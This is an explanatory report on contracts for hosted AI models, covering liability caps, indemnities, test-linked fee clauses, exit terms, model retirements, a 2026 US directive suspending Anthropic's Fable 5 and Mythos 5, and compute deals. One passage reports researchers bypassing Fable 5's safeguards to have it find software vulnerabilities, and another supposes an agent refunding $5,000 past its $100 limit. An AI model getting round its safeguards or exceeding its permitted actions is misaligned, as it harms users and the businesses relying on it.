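To recover damages, a customer must generally prove that the supplier made a promise and broke it, that the breach caused a loss, and how large the loss was. With a hosted model, the promise and its breach are often the hardest to prove.

OpenAI's 2025 warranty that its services match their documentation gives a customer grounds for some claims. If the documentation states that the API returns answers in a certain format and an update breaks that format, the software firm has a decent claim. Its claim is much weaker if the model starts to misquote fees, because OpenAI disclaims any guarantee that outputs will be accurate. A customer on the January 2026 version should check that its copy still contains the warranty. Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to enter the contract and that doing so doesn't break its own corporate rules. It also requires customers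 to warn their users to check factual statements in outputs before relying on them, which would give it a further defence.

Even a customer who proves a breach faces two limits on how much they can recover. The first is the exclusion of indirect or consequential loss. Lawyers usually trace the distinction between direct and indirect loss to *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for replacement. The mill stood idle, but its owners could not recover their lost profits, because the loss did not follow naturally from a late delivery and the carrier had no reason to expect it. Developers' terms go further and list lost profits among the excluded losses, so a customer may be unable to recover them even if the developer knew what the model was for. Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute, which a careful customer would do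 during an outage.

The second limit is the liability cap. OpenAI's 2025 agreement and Anthropic's terms both set it at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and ConductAtlas records the same formula for Google Cloud. Under OpenAI's agreement, neither limit applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If OpenAI breaches its security commitments, the cap still applies but the exclusion of indirect loss does not. Anthropic's only exception is for indemnities.

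The law can override these limits in extreme cases. California law governs both companies' contracts with most customers outside Europe. In *New England Country Foods v VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, but that companies can still limit their liability for an ordinary breach of contract. A careless update is much closer to an ordinary breach than to wilful injury.

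An indemnity can be worth far more than damages because neither developer caps it, but it covers only third-party intellectual property claims. The customer must report the claim promptly and let the developer run the defence. The indemnity may cover the software firm if a publisher sues it because the chatbot reproduced an article, but neither developer has to pay if an account holder sues the bank over a misquoted fee.

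OpenAI's Service terms exclude indemnity claims where the customer modified the output or combined it with non-OpenAI products. Anthropic has a similar exclusion for combinations, but only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination. A software firm's product usually combines the model with the firm's own software, so the firm should ask the developer to confirm in writing that ordinary use inside the chatbot doesn't forfeit the indemnity.

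### Withholding payment, ending the contract and going to court

A customer may want to withhold payment when a model fails. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets customers dispute an invoice within 30 days of the invoice date, as long as they pay the undisputed part. This works for billing errors, but OpenAI charges by usage whether or not the model's answers are right, so it could reply that the invoice was correct. Anthropic's commercial terms have no procedure for disputing an invoice. Both companies can suspend customers who pay late, so a customer who withholds payment and turns out to be wrong about the breach could lose access to the service.

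Termination for cause requires a material breach that the supplier fails to correct within 30 days of written notice. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, customers who have committed to a minimum spend don't owe the unpaid remainder if they terminate for cause, but they owe it immediately if the contract ends in another way. OpenAI could argue that the remainder is also due when a customer uses the special right to leave after OpenAI materially reduces the service, because using that right doesn't require the customer to allege a breach. A firm with two years left on its commitment would want to settle that point before sending notice. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time without giving a reason, unless they have signed a separate commitment.

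As a last resort, a customer can ask a court to order the supplier to perform the contract. Courts normally do this only if money would not be an adequate remedy, and the customer still has to identify a promise to enforce. Anthropic's customers may ask for such an order, but Anthropic doesn't promise to keep a model's quality constant and can end the contract on 30 days' notice. An order might therefore secure only another month of access to a model that still misquotes fees. It would be more useful to a customer with a contractual audit right, because a court could order the supplier to open its records.

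Many small claims aren't worth the cost of a dispute. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the party that starts an arbitration pays the filing fees, and customers can't bring class actions. But if at least 25 customers with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the claims are grouped into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. Claims over an update that harms many customers in the same way could qualify.

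### What a $2 million loss would bring

In a hypothetical example, a customer pays $1 million a year in equal monthly instalments, and an outage or a faulty update costs it $2 million. The contract provides a credit of 10% of one month's fee and caps damages at twelve months' fees.

| Situation | Recovery | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Credits are the only remedy | $8,333 | 0.4% |
| Damages are available up to the cap | $1,000,000 | 50% |
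| The whole loss is excluded consequential loss | $0 | 0% |

Part of the loss will often count as direct. Suppose the customer spent $300,000 correcting wrong bills and lost $1.7 million in sales. If an arbitrator treats only the correction costs as direct, the customer recovers $300,000. It would gain more from a clause that lists correction costs, refunds to its own customers and the price of a substitute model as direct losses than from a higher cap, because its recovery is already below the existing cap. Customers tend to negotiate hard over the cap and leave the definition of loss unchanged, which can be a mistake.

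The cap may also be lower than it looks because it depends on fees already paid. If the model fails after three months, the customer's cap may be only $250,000.

Bedrock customers are the most likely to fall in the first row. AWS makes credits the sole remedy for "any unavailability, non-performance, or other failure" to provide Bedrock, unless the customer's main agreement states otherwise. Even a month-long outage would then bring a credit of only $83,333. Google makes credits the sole remedy for missed service levels, so a customer may still have a claim for other failures, such as corrupted answers, if Google's general terms support one. A customer who buys OpenAI's models through Azure would need to check Microsoft's contract for equivalent clauses.

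Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer might reach the second row if it can prove that the service failed to match its documentation and that the loss was direct. An Anthropic customer who received wrong answers would probably recover nothing, because Anthropic made no promise about the answers.

### How common are these terms?

The most widely quoted figures come from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. Mack published them on Stanford Law School's website in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, which compares AI suppliers' contracts with those for software as a service (SaaS), ordinary software that customers use over the internet.

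| Term | AI contracts | SaaS contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the supplier's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap on the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warranty that the service matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promise to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Indemnity for third-party intellectual property claims | 33% | Not given |

Mack describes the AI contracts only as "a sampling" from various vendors and doesn't give their number. TermScout's wider database contains thousands of agreements, but that total is little help in estimating how many came from AI companies. The smallest sample that fits all the reported percentages, including a further figure of 92% for broad rights to use customers' data, is 24 contracts. Many larger samples would also fit, so 24 is only a guess. If it is right, the true share of AI contracts with a documentation warranty could be anywhere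 from about 5% to 37%. That is still below the SaaS figure, but the difference between 88% and 81% could easily be chance.

Mack's post reports how many suppliers cap their liability but doesn't give the amounts. State of AI's *The GC's AI Vendor Contract Red Lines* claims that 88% of AI vendors cap it at one month's subscription fee, and credits the law firm Jones Walker. That article may have added the one-month amount to TermScout's number. A one-month cap would limit the customer in the example to $83,333. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud all set their caps at twelve months' fees, which TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* describes as the norm for SaaS contracts too.

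The figures are also getting old. Blake (2026), in *AI Vendor Contracts Claim Broad Data Rights in 92%*, dates the study to March 2025 but was still relying on it in October 2026. The sample may include many small companies that build on other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer the intellectual property indemnity that two-thirds of the sample lacked, so the figures are a poor guide to their terms.

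### A clause that connects tests to money

Suppose the software firm has negotiated an audit right, and its auditor finds that the model now gets 10% of fee questions wrong, up from 5% last year. Under the standard terms, the developer could accept the report and owe nothing, because it never promised a 5% error rate. The firm can still use the findings to improve its own filters or to decide whether to leave. But the report could also hurt the firm, because the bank will have a better claim against it if it keeps selling the chatbot after learning about the errors.

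An audit right becomes much more valuable if the contract fixes in advance what follows from a bad result. A clause in plain words might read as follows, with figures invented for the bank's chatbot:

1. The parties agree on 5,000 questions with correct answers. An independent tester keeps them, and the supplier sees only a few samples.
2. Every quarter, and after every change to the model, the tester asks 1,000 of these questions, chosen at random, using the prompts and settings listed in the contract. The model must answer at least 92% correctly.
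3. If the model fails, the tester repeats the test within five business days with 1,000 different questions.
4. If the model fails again, the supplier has 20 business days to correct the fault or restore the previous version. It gives the tester the logs and change records needed to find the cause. The tester then tests the model once more.
5. If the model fails that test, the monthly fee falls by 20%, starting from the date of the first failed test, until the model passes.
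6. If the model has not passed within 60 days of the first failed test, the customer may end the contract. The supplier refunds unused prepaid fees, and the customer owes nothing more under any minimum commitment.
7. The fee reduction counts towards any damages for the same fault but does not replace them. The supplier pays for tests the model fails, and the customer pays for the others.

The customer can get the reduction without proving a loss or establishing whether the loss was direct. For the customer paying $1 million a year, the reduction is about $16,700 a month, which won't cover a $2 million loss. It mainly gives the supplier a reason to fix the fault. The right to leave without paying the rest of the commitment may be worth far more than the reduction.

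Buyers' lawyers have begun to draft similar terms. The Intellectual Property Owners Association's toolkit has a model service-level exhibit with headings for accuracy, hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up), refusal rate, credits and test sets. But the toolkit places its accuracy warranty in a section titled "Possible Future Issues", which suggests the drafters don't expect many suppliers to accept one yet.

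Suppliers object that they can't guarantee a model's outputs because the outputs are probabilistic. Mack reports this argument and suggests two possible answers: insurance, or warranties tiered by the complexity of the task. The objection is valid against a promise that every answer will be right, but the clause promises only a success rate. A model whose true success rate on such questions is 94% would score below 92% on about 0.4% of tests, and would fail two tests in a row only about once in 50,000 attempts. A model that had dropped to 90% would fail both about 96% of the time. Luck has a large effect only near the threshold. A model at exactly 92% would fail both tests a little more than a fifth of the time, so a cautious supplier will want a threshold somewhat below the model's usual score.

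The other common objection is that the customer's prompts affect the results. The clause deals with this by specifying the prompts and settings for the test. Suppose the model scores 94% with the prompts in the contract, but the live chatbot scores 88% with prompts the firm has rewritten. The model has passed, and the firm has to fix its prompts. If the model also scores 88% with the agreed prompts, the supplier can't blame the rewrite.

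A harder case is a new model that is better overall but responds badly to prompts written for the old one. Treating this as a simple failure would be unfair. The contract could let the supplier propose new prompts during the correction period and require the customer to accept them if the model then passes without costing more to run. The customer should still be able to keep using the old version while making the change.

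A developer with thousands of customers also has a practical reason to refuse, because it can't maintain a separate test for each of them. It could more easily promise to keep the previous snapshot available to all of them. The full clause is more likely to appear in the contract between the bank and the software firm.

### When the software firm has no matching promise

According to the Mondaq article on AI agents, software firms say they can't promise more than the developer does because they often learn about changes to a model at the same time as everyone else, can't see its training data and can't test every answer it might give.

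Their customers reply that the firm chose the model, built its product around it and charges for the result. They add that a supplier usually remains responsible for its subcontractors. If the firm excludes all liability for the model, the bank has nobody to claim from.

The two sides had much the same argument when software moved to the cloud. Some software firms wanted to exclude cloud outages from their service levels, treat them as events beyond anyone's control, or pay customers only what they themselves recovered from the cloud company. Customers resisted, and over time the firms managed the risk through backup systems, recovery plans, insurance and higher prices. They accepted more responsibility for uptime even without a matching promise from the cloud company.

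Mondaq's article argues that models are a harder case than cloud services, because a cloud outage stops the product while a change to the model can alter what the product does. After an update, an agent that handles complaints may stay online but start issuing credits it would previously have refused. OpenAI makes customers who use its own agent features responsible for what the agents do, so they can't pass this risk back to OpenAI.

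The firm's worry is reasonable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it sells the chatbot to 20 banks for $1 million a year each and pays the developer $2 million a year. A faulty update then causes each bank a direct loss of $500,000. If the firm has promised each bank damages up to a year's fees, it owes $10 million. Even if it can prove that the developer broke a promise, it can recover at most $2 million, so it loses $8 million. Because one update can hurt all 20 banks in the same week, the firm can't rely on income from unaffected customers to cover the losses. An insurer that covered many firms using the same model would have the same problem on a larger scale.

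A fee reduction is much easier for the firm to bear. If every bank's fee falls by 20% for two months, the firm gives up about $667,000 of its $20 million in annual revenue. It can also limit the damage by pinning a snapshot, testing updates before its customers receive them and keeping a second model ready. The banks can't easily do these things, which is a good reason for the firm to bear at least part of the risk.

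The article suggests a similar compromise. The firm would promise that the agent follows an agreed workflow and meets defined criteria, without guaranteeing every decision it makes. The firm would also take full responsibility for things it controls, such as how it protects data, what it permits the agent to do and what records the agent leaves. If an agent with permission to refund up to $100 refunds $5,000, the firm should pay, whatever the developer did to the model, unless the bank's own instructions caused the error. If the developer changes the model, the firm would give notice, explain the likely effect and test a substitute. The bank could restrict what the agent does in the meantime.

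The bank should also check who receives any credits. If a firm supplies the bank with Google Cloud under Google's reseller programme, Google Cloud gives outage credits to the firm, not the bank. The bank gets a share only if its contract with the firm requires the firm to pass the credits on.

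## How can a customer leave, and what if the supplier ends access first?

An API customer can usually end its contract without much trouble and keep its own prompts, logs and test questions. It can't take the model, so it has to retest everything it built on that model with a replacement. Sometimes the supplier ends access first, by retiring the model, ending the contract or obeying a government order, and the customer has to do the same work at a time it didn't choose.

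### What the customer can take with it

| Item | Can the customer take it? | Use with another model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and instructions | Yes, if it owns them and has copies | Usually need rewriting |
| Logs of questions and answers | Yes, if it stored them or the contract requires an export | Show what people really ask |
| Test questions with correct answers | Yes | Work unchanged |
| Examples for fine-tuning | Yes | Can tune the new model, with some legal limits |
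| Embeddings | Often | Need recalculating |
| Fine-tuned weights | Usually not, for a closed model | Little or none |
| The model | No, unless its weights are public | Not applicable |

Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals*, a law firm's guide for buyers, says customers often can't move a proprietary model, so it recommends a contractual right to export the material around it, including prompt libraries, evaluation sets, tuning data and logs. This right is important for the bank with the chatbot because the software firm probably wrote the prompts and test questions. If the contract doesn't give the bank rights to them, it may leave with only old conversations and little idea of how the chatbot worked.

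Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A chatbot can use them to find the right page of the bank's fee schedule before it answers. Embeddings from different models are incompatible, so a new model can't search the old ones. The firm has to keep the original documents and convert them again when it switches models.

Fine-tuning produces either a full set of new weights or a small add-on, called an adapter, that works only with the base model. With a closed model, both normally stay on the supplier's servers. The customer can tune a replacement on the same examples, but it should check who wrote them. If it trains an open-weight model on two years of OpenAI's answers so that it can stop paying OpenAI, OpenAI would have a fair argument that the customer broke the ban on using outputs to develop competing models. Examples written by the customer's own staff don't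 carry this risk. The contract could resolve the issue by allowing the customer to use its own logs to tune a replacement model for its own product.

The retesting takes longer than the export. A new model may give the right fee but still break the chatbot, for example by writing a full sentence where the bank's software expects a number. It may also refuse different requests or follow an old instruction too literally. Suppose the chatbot handles eight kinds of task in three languages, and for each of the 24 combinations the firm grades 680 answers, the number it needed earlier to notice a fall from 90% to 85%. At two minutes an answer, grading takes about 540 hours, or nearly 14 weeks for one person. An AI model could do much of the grading, but somebody would have to check its work.

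### How much notice suppliers give

Suppliers mostly explain in their documentation, rather than in their contracts, how they retire models. The periods below date from 2025, and a supplier can change them by editing a web page, so a customer should check the current period before signing.

| Supplier | Published practice in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model |
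| OpenAI | A date for each model; three months' notice for the GPT-4.5 preview |
| Google Cloud | For stable Gemini models, generally a retirement date about a year after release |
| Microsoft Azure | For OpenAI models in general release, at least 60 days' notice |
| Amazon Bedrock | At least 12 months' availability and six months' notice |

These are all published policies. Anthropic's 60 days offer limited security, because its commercial terms let it end the whole contract on 30 days' notice. A customer on OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a slightly better argument, because its documentation warranty arguably covers any retirement date OpenAI has announced. A date in the order form would give the customer a stronger argument than either of these.

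A reseller may keep a model available for longer than its developer does. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired one of its Command R models in September 2025, and Bedrock served it for another eleven months. A customer who needs more time can check other hosts, but should retest the model there because filters and settings differ.

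Some suppliers retire a model without returning an error. Groq, a host, documents that it automatically redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. The chatbot stays online, but the firm may not realize that it needs to retest.

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would end access to Codex, an early model for writing code. The suggested replacement, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took requests in a different format and did not then return log probabilities, so customers whose programs depended on the old format or on log probabilities could not switch just by changing the model name. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex and that nobody could reproduce their results without it. After complaints, OpenAI kept the model available to researchers through an access programme.

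Codex was a free beta, so its users had little bargaining power. A paying customer could have asked for a named snapshot to stay available for a minimum period, say 18 months, and for six months' notice of withdrawal after that. Either term would have prevented the three-day scramble. The case also suggests that nobody should build a product on a preview without a replacement ready.

### When a government ends access

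Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, including its own foreign-national employees. It disabled both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but kept its other models online.

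CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". American customers therefore lost access to a model even though the government hadn't told Anthropic to cut them off. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the directive as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind.

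The government acted after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft waited slightly longer, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

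Anthropic relied on the directive and cited no contract clause, though its standard terms allow suspension for illegality. No contract could have obliged it to break the law, so a promise of six months' notice would not have helped the customer.

A customer could still have bargained over the consequences. The contract could have stopped minimum payments during the suspension, refunded prepaid fees and offered another model at no higher price. It could also have required Anthropic to restore access first to customers who could show that the order didn't apply to them. Something like this happened on 26 June, when the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. Such a clause would be more useful to a company whose own staff use the model than to a bank with a public chatbot.

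The customer would also need time to retest the model after access was restored. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. When it blocked a request, the system told the user and passed the request to the older Opus 4.8. Some users soon reported that Fable 5 performed worse than before. Whether or not they were right, a customer who switched back on 1 July without retesting was relying on earlier results from a system with different filters.

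A second cloud account would not have protected anyone, because the shutdown also covered the cloud platforms. A customer that had kept its prompts working on Opus 4.8 could have moved back the same evening. Another American developer's newest model might have been a poor backup, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic warns of similar government actions in future in its prospectus for selling shares to the public, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

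### When a rival buys the customer

Cursor, an AI coding tool, had used OpenAI's models for nearly four years when SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company on 14 August 2026. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, which develops the competing Grok models. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI relied on a term in a custom agreement that gave it a limited period to cancel after a change of control, meaning a change in who owns or controls the customer. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of a breach. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Twitter, after Elon Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's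 terms of service.

OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the maximum the contract provided. Engadget reports in *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* that Cursor could choose an earlier date. Existing models stayed available in the meantime, but OpenAI withheld future ones, including Astra. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor after the shutoff by connecting their own API accounts and paying standard prices.

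OpenAI did not cut off access. On 12 November, it extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement contains stronger protections for how its models and their outputs may be used. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind, but Clubic repeats a guess by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its own share offering.

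Cursor's 76-day notice period was close to the 90 days in SpaceX's own compute agreement with the AI startup Reflection, which Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) described. But a coding tool that can't offer new models may start losing users well before it loses access to the old ones. Cursor would probably have benefited more from access to new releases during the notice period than from an extra month of the old models.

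A narrower change-of-control clause would have helped even more. OpenAI was legitimately worried that a competitor might train its own models on the outputs, so it was unlikely to give up its right to cancel. But the clause could have let OpenAI cancel only if the new owner refused specified safeguards, such as separate accounts, limits on who could see the outputs and an audit of their use. The December agreement suggests that safeguards could eventually satisfy OpenAI, although only the two companies know what they are.

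The bank faces a similar risk if a developer's rival buys the software firm. The bank could require the firm to forward any termination notice from the developer within two business days. It could also reserve the right to connect the chatbot to its own account with the developer, as Cursor's users could. This would keep the chatbot running only if the developer objects to the firm and not to the bank.

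### What to put in an exit clause

Walter (2026), in *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question*, a lawyer's advice to companies that buy AI tools, recommends that contracts cover changes in price, usage limits, terms and models as well as the end of the service. A clause for the chatbot could work as follows, with invented figures:

1. The exit terms apply when either side ends the contract, the supplier retires the snapshot, a suspension lasts more than five days, the price rises by more than 10% or the supplier changes its terms in a way that harms the customer's product.
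2. The supplier gives 180 days' notice. If the law forces it to act sooner, it tells the customer within 24 hours, unless the law forbids that too.
3. Until the notice period ends, the supplier keeps serving the same snapshot at the old price and with the same rate limits. Minimum payments stop when the customer moves its traffic.
4. Within ten business days of a request, the supplier exports the customer's prompts and settings as plain text, and its logs, tuning examples and test results in a common format that other software can read. Each log entry names the snapshot and the time.
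5. The supplier provides 40 hours of engineering help, free if the supplier caused the exit and otherwise at a price fixed in the contract. It answers reasonable questions from the replacement supplier.
6. The supplier deletes its copies within 30 days after the customer confirms that the export works, and certifies this in writing.

Morgan Lewis suggests that buyers ask what they would need to switch suppliers within 90 to 180 days. Many customers could manage in 90 days, but the bank's grading would take 14 weeks (98 days), so it would be wise to ask for 180 days or hire more graders.

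Suppliers can fairly object to the third step because a model takes up expensive chips even when few people use it, and an old one may have weaknesses that the developer has fixed only in its successor. The parties could agree on a higher price after the first 90 days, or let a reseller serve the model for the rest of the period.

Deletion must come after the export. Under OpenAI's usual 30-day limit, a firm that discovers a corrupted file on day 31 cannot get another copy from OpenAI. A small trial export each year would show whether the format is usable.

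The most useful protection is a second model that the customer has already tested, and the customer has to arrange this itself. It can write prompts for that model and run 1,000 test questions through it every month. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, the monthly tests cost about $47 a year, plus grading. The customer could also send the second model a small share of real traffic, since tests don't reveal everything. After the June shutdown, an older model or one whose weights the customer holds looks safer than the newest model from another developer.

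### Why developers resist escrow of model weights

In an ordinary software escrow, the supplier leaves its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if a specified event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. A customer could ask a developer to deposit a model's weights in the same way. In theory, the customer could then keep running the exact model it had tested.

Developers have strong reasons to refuse to give customers the weights. The weights are among their most valuable secrets, and every extra copy is another that could be stolen. A retired model may also resemble its successor closely enough to help a competitor. And a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model after releasing its weights. This matters particularly for models like Fable 5, whose safety depends partly on classifiers that run alongside them, because a customer who received only the weights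 would not have the classifiers.

The customer might not be able to do much with the weights anyway. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take up 1,000 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Renting 16 such chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $420,000 a year, not counting the engineers to run them. The deposit would also have to include the software that serves the model, its settings and its filters, and someone would have to test that it all worked together.

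Escrow would not have helped in June either, because releasing weights to a foreign customer could fall under export controls. If a supplier goes bankrupt, American law gives some protection to companies that hold licences to its intellectual property, including under related agreements such as escrow. But an API customer normally buys access to a service and holds no licence to the weights, so the contract would have to grant one.

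A promise to keep serving the model is more realistic. The developer could allow a cloud platform that already holds the model to serve it for another year if the developer fails or withdraws the model. The weights would stay where they are, and the platform could keep the filters running. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A customer who needs the weights would do better to choose an open-weight model, at least as the backup.

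### What the EU Data Act adds

The EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services a legal right to switch suppliers since 12 September 2025. The contract can require at most two months' notice. A transition of up to 30 days follows, during which the supplier must help with the move and keep the service running. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the supplier can justify a transition of up to seven months. The customer can also extend the transition once. After the transition, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data before the supplier erases it. Without an extension, a customer that gave notice on 1 March 2027 could start the transition by 1 May, finish it by 31 May and retrieve data until at least 30 June.

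Until 12 January 2027, suppliers may charge for switching up to what it costs them, and after that they may charge nothing. Ending the charges will save model customers very little, because text takes up little space. A million conversations of five kilobytes each fill five gigabytes, which would cost 50 cents to transfer at ten cents a gigabyte.

The Act does not mention model APIs. It covers services that give customers on-demand network access to a shared pool of "configurable, scalable and elastic computing resources". A developer could argue that its customers buy answers, not computing resources, and have very little to configure. A customer could reply that the Act is meant to cover software as a service, whose users don't configure the servers either. It could add that API customers share machines with others and can go from ten requests to ten thousand without asking anyone. The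 customer's argument seems somewhat stronger, especially for Bedrock and similar platforms, which are part of a general cloud service.

Even if the Act applies, the customer won't get the model. Suppliers must export data including the customer's inputs and outputs, but not the supplier's trade secrets or intellectual property. A customer might claim an adapter because its own data helped create it, but the developer would probably answer that the adapter reveals how its model works. Only suppliers of basic infrastructure, such as servers and storage, must help the customer achieve comparable results with the new service. Test versions are exempt, and some of the rules don't apply to custom-built services.

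The Act also doesn't count early termination penalties as switching charges. A firm with two years left on a minimum commitment to OpenAI could therefore have a right to leave within months and still owe much of the remaining commitment.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed looser switching rules for customized services and smaller suppliers, mainly for contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025. The proposal would keep the ban on switching charges. A customer with an older contract should check whether the EU has adopted these changes before relying on the Act.

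Whatever its scope, the Act would have done little for Cursor. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) observed that Europe's switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a supplier, but not those whose supplier ends access. Unless other rules apply, such as those on exit planning for banks, a customer whose supplier ends access is protected only by the notice period in its contract.

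## What can each side demand in a compute agreement?

A compute supplier can usually demand payment, lawful use of its machines and the power to cut off a customer who breaks its rules. A developer with enough money can demand chips by a fixed date, protection for its model weights and some notice before it loses capacity. Suppliers don't seem to have bargained for a right to test developers' models for safety, although they could ask for one. These terms also affect API customers, who may lose access if the developer loses its chips.

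Few of these agreements are public. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, filed redacted copies of some customer contracts when it listed its shares in 2025. According to its prospectus, most of its revenue came from take-or-pay contracts, under which customers pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it. The agreements between SpaceX and Anthropic are a better example because both companies have described the price and exit terms in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

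### The terms in June and in October

In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. SpaceX also develops the Grok models, so Anthropic was renting from a competitor. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compare the terms that SpaceX published in June with those that Anthropic published in October. (Cape Fear Advisors is a newsletter that analyses securities filings. It discloses that it uses Anthropic's Claude in its research.)

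| | SpaceX's prospectus, June | Anthropic's filing, October |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total over the term | About $44–46 billion at the full rate | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of term | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 |
| First notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days, either side | 90 days, either side |

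Anthropic kept these terms in its amended filing of 10 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

SpaceX and its chief executive, Elon Musk, gave differing public accounts of the exit terms in the company's agreement with Anthropic. SpaceX's May filing, quoted in Willison (2026), said either party could terminate on 90 days' notice and mentioned no initial period. On 28 May, CNA reported that Musk had described a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day notice "thereafter". The June prospectus gave an initial period of three months followed by 90 days' notice, or roughly 180 days in total. But a reader of Musk's post could reasonably conclude that neither party could give notice until after day 180, making the minimum 270 days. At $1.25 billion a month, the extra 90 days would have cost Anthropic about $3.7 billion. A contract should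 therefore state the first date on which a party can give valid notice.

Anthropic's October filing gives the months but not the days, so the earliest exit dates are slightly uncertain. If either side gives notice in January 2027, one agreement ends between early April and about the end of April, depending on the day of notice. If either side gives notice in March, the other ends between the end of May and about the end of June.

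### What 90 days' notice is worth

At full delivery, 90 days of the SpaceX capacity costs Anthropic

$3.1 billion × 12 × 90/365 ≈ $9.2 billion.

The same calculation for the June terms gives $3.7 billion.

The notice period is worth up to $9.2 billion to SpaceX if it needs at least 90 days to find another tenant, because the chips would otherwise sit idle during the search. It is worth much less if a new tenant is already waiting. SpaceX can't count on receiving the maximum of $120.5 billion. If it delivers everything by 1 December 2026 and one side gives notice as soon as it can, SpaceX will receive between $13 billion and $22 billion from that date, or 11–18% of the maximum. The range is wide because Anthropic doesn't disclose how the fee is divided between the two agreements.

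According to Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026), one unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and an unnamed source told Bloomberg that the customer was Anthropic.

The notice period gives Anthropic time to move its work elsewhere and fixes the price in the meantime. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has argued that if data centres become scarce, SpaceX could give notice and offer the same capacity back at two or three times the price (Teslarati's *SpaceX's Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it*). Musk answered that "it works both ways", because SpaceX's revenue will fall if compute becomes cheap. The effect of 90 days at the old price would be as follows:

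| Market price after the notice | Effect on Anthropic over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Triples | Saves $18.4 billion |
| Doubles | Saves $9.2 billion |
| Halves | Overpays by $4.6 billion |

A price rise is plausible. In June, Anthropic's fee came to about $3,850 per chip per month for roughly 325,000 chips. The same month, Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $8,360 per chip per month for 110,000 chips. Google's chips may be newer or come with more equipment, so the prices aren't directly comparable, but SpaceX clearly had other customers willing to pay a lot.

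If Anthropic lost the capacity and could not replace it, its loss would exceed the rent. Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At that ratio, $9.2 billion of compute corresponds to about $19 billion of revenue. The actual loss over 90 days would probably be smaller, because less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year was for serving customers, and it could postpone some research to keep serving them.

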